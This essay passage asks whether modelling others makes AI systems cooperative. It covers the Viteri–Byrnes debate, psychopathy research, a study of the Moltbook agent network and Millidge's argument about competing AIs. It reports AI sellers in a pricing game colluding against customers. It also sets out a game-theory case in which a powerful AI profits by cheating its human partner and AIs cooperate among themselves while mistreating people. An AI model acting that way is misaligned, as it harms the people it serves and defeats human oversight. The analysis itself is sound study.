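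## Whether contact with others makes a system social or cooperative

Premise 5 also includes the claim that needing to model and communicate with others leads to cooperation. Claude is a poor test of this because its developers trained it to be helpful. A more relevant thought experiment is whether an AI would grow up kind if people raised it like a child.

### A childhood for an AI

Viteri imagined an AI that has a loving mother and has to learn to play well with its peers. He argued that if the AI was capable enough, its upbringing would matter more than its hardware and learning algorithm. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, replied that the effect of an upbringing depends on what is being raised. A loving home would have no effect on a rock. A program could live with the family but learn only about chess, if it wandered round the house until it found a chessboard and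 then played against itself for ten years.

Viteri called the chess program less of an AI than GPT-4, because it would fail in most environments. Byrnes thought this was circular if "AI" already meant something human-like. But Viteri also had an argument that competition would make capable systems alike:

1. The better a system communicates, both internally and with others, the better it can optimise.
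2. Competition gets tougher as systems become more capable, and it weeds out designs that communicate badly.
3. Others stop talking to a dishonest communicator, so competition favours honest ones.
4. Highly capable systems will therefore tend to cooperate and to have values like ours.

He even expected that octopuses would have fairly human values by the time they invented modern AI, because they would have needed factories, supply chains and large-scale cooperation to invent it.

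Step 1 is based on the idea that communication lets a system bring more computing power to a problem. Viteri measures communication by how many times a message halves the receiver's uncertainty, so Ada's shout, which narrows two valleys to one, counts as one unit. But his measure includes communication inside a system, so a large computer whose parts exchange data quickly would score well without any contact with other agents. Step 1 therefore gives such a system no reason to be social.

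Byrnes objected to step 2 on the grounds that Viteri had considered only networks that learn by prediction. An animal eats when it is hungry even if it has never seen another animal eat, because its brain makes eating rewarding. A network trained only to predict what it sees and hears would learn when people say they are hungry, but it would learn to ignore any hunger signal of its own, since the signal wouldn't help it predict anything. Human brains evidently use other methods too, as the case of the Nicaraguan children who created a language without an existing one to copy suggests.

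Viteri expected competition to eventually eliminate the alternatives. But he expected AI to become smart before it became wise, and thought it might be able to destroy people before competition had made it cooperative.

His example for step 3 is a "kindergarten" of language models that exchange messages while each learns to predict text from the internet. A model with information useful to the others is worth talking to, and one that lies or rambles loses its partners. This works only if the others can detect lies and switch to other partners. Byrnes answered that the high-functioning sociopaths he had known communicated as much as anybody, and probably more than average.

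Viteri replied that evolution removes sociopathy to the extent that sociopathy reduces communication, "which is why we are not all sociopaths". He added that a sociopath who founded a useful company might increase communication overall, and admitted this made his theory "conveniently hard to test".

Competition can also leave some exploiters in place permanently. Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, discuss the *hawk-dove game*, in which hawks fight for a prize and doves give way. Suppose the prize is worth 2 and losing a fight costs 40. Two doves get 1 each, a hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two hawks average −19 each. If one player in twenty is a hawk, a hawk earns

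0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95

on average, and so does a dove. Neither type can grow at the other's expense. Hawks do well when they are rare, so selection keeps them rare without eliminating them.

Byrnes asked what would happen if someone built an AI exactly like a sociopath's brain and raised it in a loving family. Viteri agreed that it could become a sociopath. He revised his claim to say that upbringing matters more than design above some unspecified level of competence. Byrnes doubted this too, because cruel people can be very competent. He added that twin and adoption studies find that personality, including antisocial personality, depends substantially on genes and very little on differences in how parents raise their children.

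Those studies count against the idea that a good home is enough to make someone kind. They can't show that company is unnecessary, because nearly all the children in them had it. Some of the monkeys Harlow raised in isolation later neglected or attacked their young, which suggests that company is necessary for some species.

### Psychopathy

The people Byrnes described resemble those with psychopathy, a set of personality traits that includes low empathy, impulsiveness and manipulating others. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that between 1% and 4.5% of adults have psychopathy, though the traits vary by degree across the whole population.

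*Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *cognitive empathy*, recognising what someone feels, from *affective empathy*, sharing the feeling. According to a popular theory, people with psychopathy have normal cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy. That would explain how they can charm and manipulate people without minding the harm.

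Several studies fit this theory. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies all got full marks on standard theory-of-mind tasks, but the tasks were therefore too easy to reveal a slight weakness. A review, *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, describes a study of 110 adults in which those with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. *Dissecting empathy* reports the same contrast in two studies of children.

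However, Song and colleagues combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks. This remained true when they left out tasks that people could pass without thinking about mental states or separating another person's view from their own. Burghart and colleagues likewise cite two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy.

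A more recent study, *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, seems to contradict this. Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed 92 adults a film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters thought and felt. Participants who scored higher for "meanness", which covers callousness and exploiting others, made fewer mistakes, and in particular were less likely to read too much into what the characters did.

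But the participants' average scores were oddly higher for meanness (44) than for boldness (26). When Burghart and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to members of the public and to patients in a forensic hospital, both groups scored higher for boldness. Gillespie and Abu-Akel's scale may have been scored in reverse, in which case their result would agree with Song and colleagues' after all. It would be unwise to rely on Gillespie and Abu-Akel's result until someone repeats the study.

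People with strong psychopathic traits probably understand others somewhat less well on average, but many understand them well enough to pass the tests. This is a problem for premise 5 if it says that modelling others always brings concern for them. It is less of a problem for the weaker claim that modelling tends to bring concern. The average deficit might seem to support that claim, but a lack of concern could instead cause the deficit, since someone who doesn't care how others feel has less reason to attend to them.

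*Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* describes an old idea that highly psychopathic people understand emotional information but don't use it to guide their behaviour. They would then resemble the language models that predicted an opponent's moves but failed to exploit them. A manipulator, however, does use the information, for his own purposes. Byrnes suspects that the human brain has a specific mechanism for kindness towards friends and relatives, and that it works abnormally in certain personality disorders. If so, a designer who wanted a kind AI would have to add such a mechanism as well as an ability to model others.

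### A social network for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) used 290,251 posts and 1,836,711 comments from Moltbook's first twelve days to test whether contact changes such agents. They define AI socialisation as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway.

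They looked for socialisation at three levels. For society as a whole, they used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how similar the posts were. The average post soon barely changed from day to day, but individual posts stayed very different from one another, and agents kept picking up new phrases and dropping old ones.

For individual agents, they ran three tests:

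- *Drift*: they compared the first and second halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed little, the most active changed least, and agents were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.
- *Feedback*: they took an agent's posts ten at a time and checked whether the next ten were more like the popular ones and less like the unpopular ones.
- *Influence*: they checked whether an agent's next 20 posts were more like a post it had commented on than its previous 20 had been.

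The feedback test uses a score called *net progress*:

NP = Δ(unpopular) − Δ(popular)

where each Δ is the change in the agent's distance from those posts. If an agent's distance from its popular posts fell from 0.30 to 0.25 and its distance from its unpopular ones rose from 0.30 to 0.32, its score would be 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. On Moltbook, the scores centred on zero and looked much the same when Li and colleagues shuffled the votes at random. The influence test also gave results centred on zero, much like those for posts the agent had not commented on.

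At the group level, Li and colleagues looked for lasting leaders and shared points of reference. A different handful of agents stood out each day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts.

The agents interacted a great deal but showed almost no measurable socialisation. They could still coordinate when they had an incentive. During the study, they wrote thousands of posts as part of creating joke cryptocurrencies.

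Some of the interaction was hardly social. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of the comments, and the busiest would have had to post nearly ten a minute around the clock. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares the site to a forum where agents broadcast to one another, with little sign of lasting commitments or relationships. The agents may not always have been acting for themselves. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites a report in which the security company Wiz calls the site a network "any human can control". Li and colleagues also measured mainly what agents wrote about and the phrases they used, but an agent could become more polite or learn whom to trust while still writing about the same subjects.

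The biggest doubt is whether the result applies to agents that keep learning. A language model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so an agent on Moltbook can carry something from one session to the next only if it saves notes and reads them later. Without such notes, an agent would not become very socialised. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) included some Moltbook agents that were told to keep no memory and start every session afresh.

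When training does change the network, contact can have a large effect. For example, the learners in Weis and colleagues' experiment came to cooperate by adapting to one another. *The Moltbook Files* reports that further training on Moltbook posts made language models' answers less accurate and lowered their scores on alignment tests to between 70% and 80%. An agent that kept learning from Moltbook might therefore become socialised, in the sense that interaction changed it lastingly, without becoming more cooperative.

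### Wolves, dolphins and bacteria

Modelling others may not guarantee cooperation, and Downes and colleagues argue that cooperation can evolve without complex thought. Bacteria can sustain *public goods*, benefits that some cells use resources to produce and their neighbours can share. Organisms that follow fixed habits can also evolve to cooperate in the stag hunt if they tend to meet others with the same habits.

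Suppose almost all organisms in Ada and Ben's version of the game hunt hare and earn 3. A rare stag hunter that met others at random would almost always hunt alone and earn nothing. But if offspring stay close to their relatives, a stag hunter may meet another stag hunter in a share *r* of its encounters and earn about 4*r* on average. If *r* is above 3/4, this is more than 3, so stag hunters would leave more offspring and spread, although none of them predicts anything.

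Animals that do keep track of one another cooperate more flexibly. In Yellowstone National Park, wolves hunting elk succeed more often as their group grows to four. Larger groups do no better, because some wolves hold back and let others take the risks. Bison are more dangerous, and researchers never saw a lone wolf kill one. Success against bison rises with group size up to about eleven wolves. Packs of four or fewer are about half as likely to start chasing bison as elk. The wolves evidently respond to how many companions they have and what they are hunting, but there is no evidence that they signal to coordinate the hunt.

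Some dolphins may communicate to coordinate their hunting. Off Florida, one bottlenose dolphin drives fish towards a line of others and gives a distinctive whistle before it starts. Off Hawaii, groups of 16 to 28 spinner dolphins herd fish into a tight circle and take turns darting in to feed, and researchers saw no cheating. The spinner dolphins click more as they change formation, but the clicks may be cues rather than signals, since dolphins also click to find their way.

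Downes and colleagues use these cases to argue against Tomasello's view that joint intentions and commitments are uniquely human. They think the abilities involved, such as following another animal's gaze and anticipating its actions, evolved separately and gradually. Tomasello could reply that wolves, unlike human partners, don't feel bound to share the kill. But commitment would then be a special feature of human cooperation rather than a requirement for all cooperation.

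Some cooperative abilities may have begun with tolerating others more than with understanding them, since an animal that doesn't attack its neighbours can stay close enough to work with them. Downes and colleagues describe Wrangham's proposal that domesticated animals became better at cooperating as a side effect of selection against aggression, and that something similar happened to our ancestors.

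### Competition among AIs

Viteri relied on competition to produce good values, while others fear that it would destroy them. If AIs could copy themselves quickly and had to fight for resources, those that spent anything on kindness might lose to those that spent everything on growth. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, answered this worry in a talk that he published in January 2026. Humans came out of fierce competition too, he argued, and it gave them friendship, fairness and anger at cheats, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. He expects competing AIs to develop values that we would recognise under six conditions:

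- The agents have roughly equal power, so that several together can restrain any one of them.
- They can gain from trading or working together.
- Cheating and deception are possible, so they need values that discourage both.
- They remember how others behaved, and reputations spread.
- They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

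The prisoner's dilemma shows why memory and repeated dealings matter. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that cheats a cooperative partner gains an extra 2 immediately. If the partner then refuses to cooperate again, the cheater gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Cheating therefore benefits the agent only if it expects less than one more round on average.

Millidge lists several ways in which AIs might not meet the conditions. They might merge instead of trading, or care so exclusively about one thing that they had nothing to trade. They might read one another's internal states so well that deception became impossible, and they would then not need values to prevent it. Or they might have enough computing power to work out exactly when to betray someone. Some would then always cooperate, but only because their calculations always favoured it.

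A more serious problem is that AIs may meet all six conditions among themselves but not in their dealings with people. Suppose a powerful AI does almost as well without its human partner, earning 2.9 a round alone and 3 by cooperating. Cheating still gains it 2 but now loses it only 0.1 a round, so honesty would benefit it only if it expected at least 20 more rounds. If it did better alone, honesty would never benefit it. AIs could then keep their promises to one another and treat people however they liked. The AI sellers in Anthropic's pricing game cooperated very well, at the expense of their customers. Viteri admits a similar gap in his argument, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips could also be superb at coordinating.

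People care for babies and animals that can't repay them, so values that began as a way to cooperate can extend further. But this may depend on what Byrnes thinks is built into human brains, which AIs might not have. Millidge says he has no good answer to what people should do in a world of many AIs. He suggests aligning as many AIs as possible so they can restrain the others, and connecting human brains to computers so people can take part.

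Whether a system becomes cooperative also depends a lot on who selects it. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people can favour docile AIs even in a ruthless market, because buyers and developers choose which systems to keep. It agrees that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced and competed without supervision. Their survival would then no longer depend on whether people wanted them.
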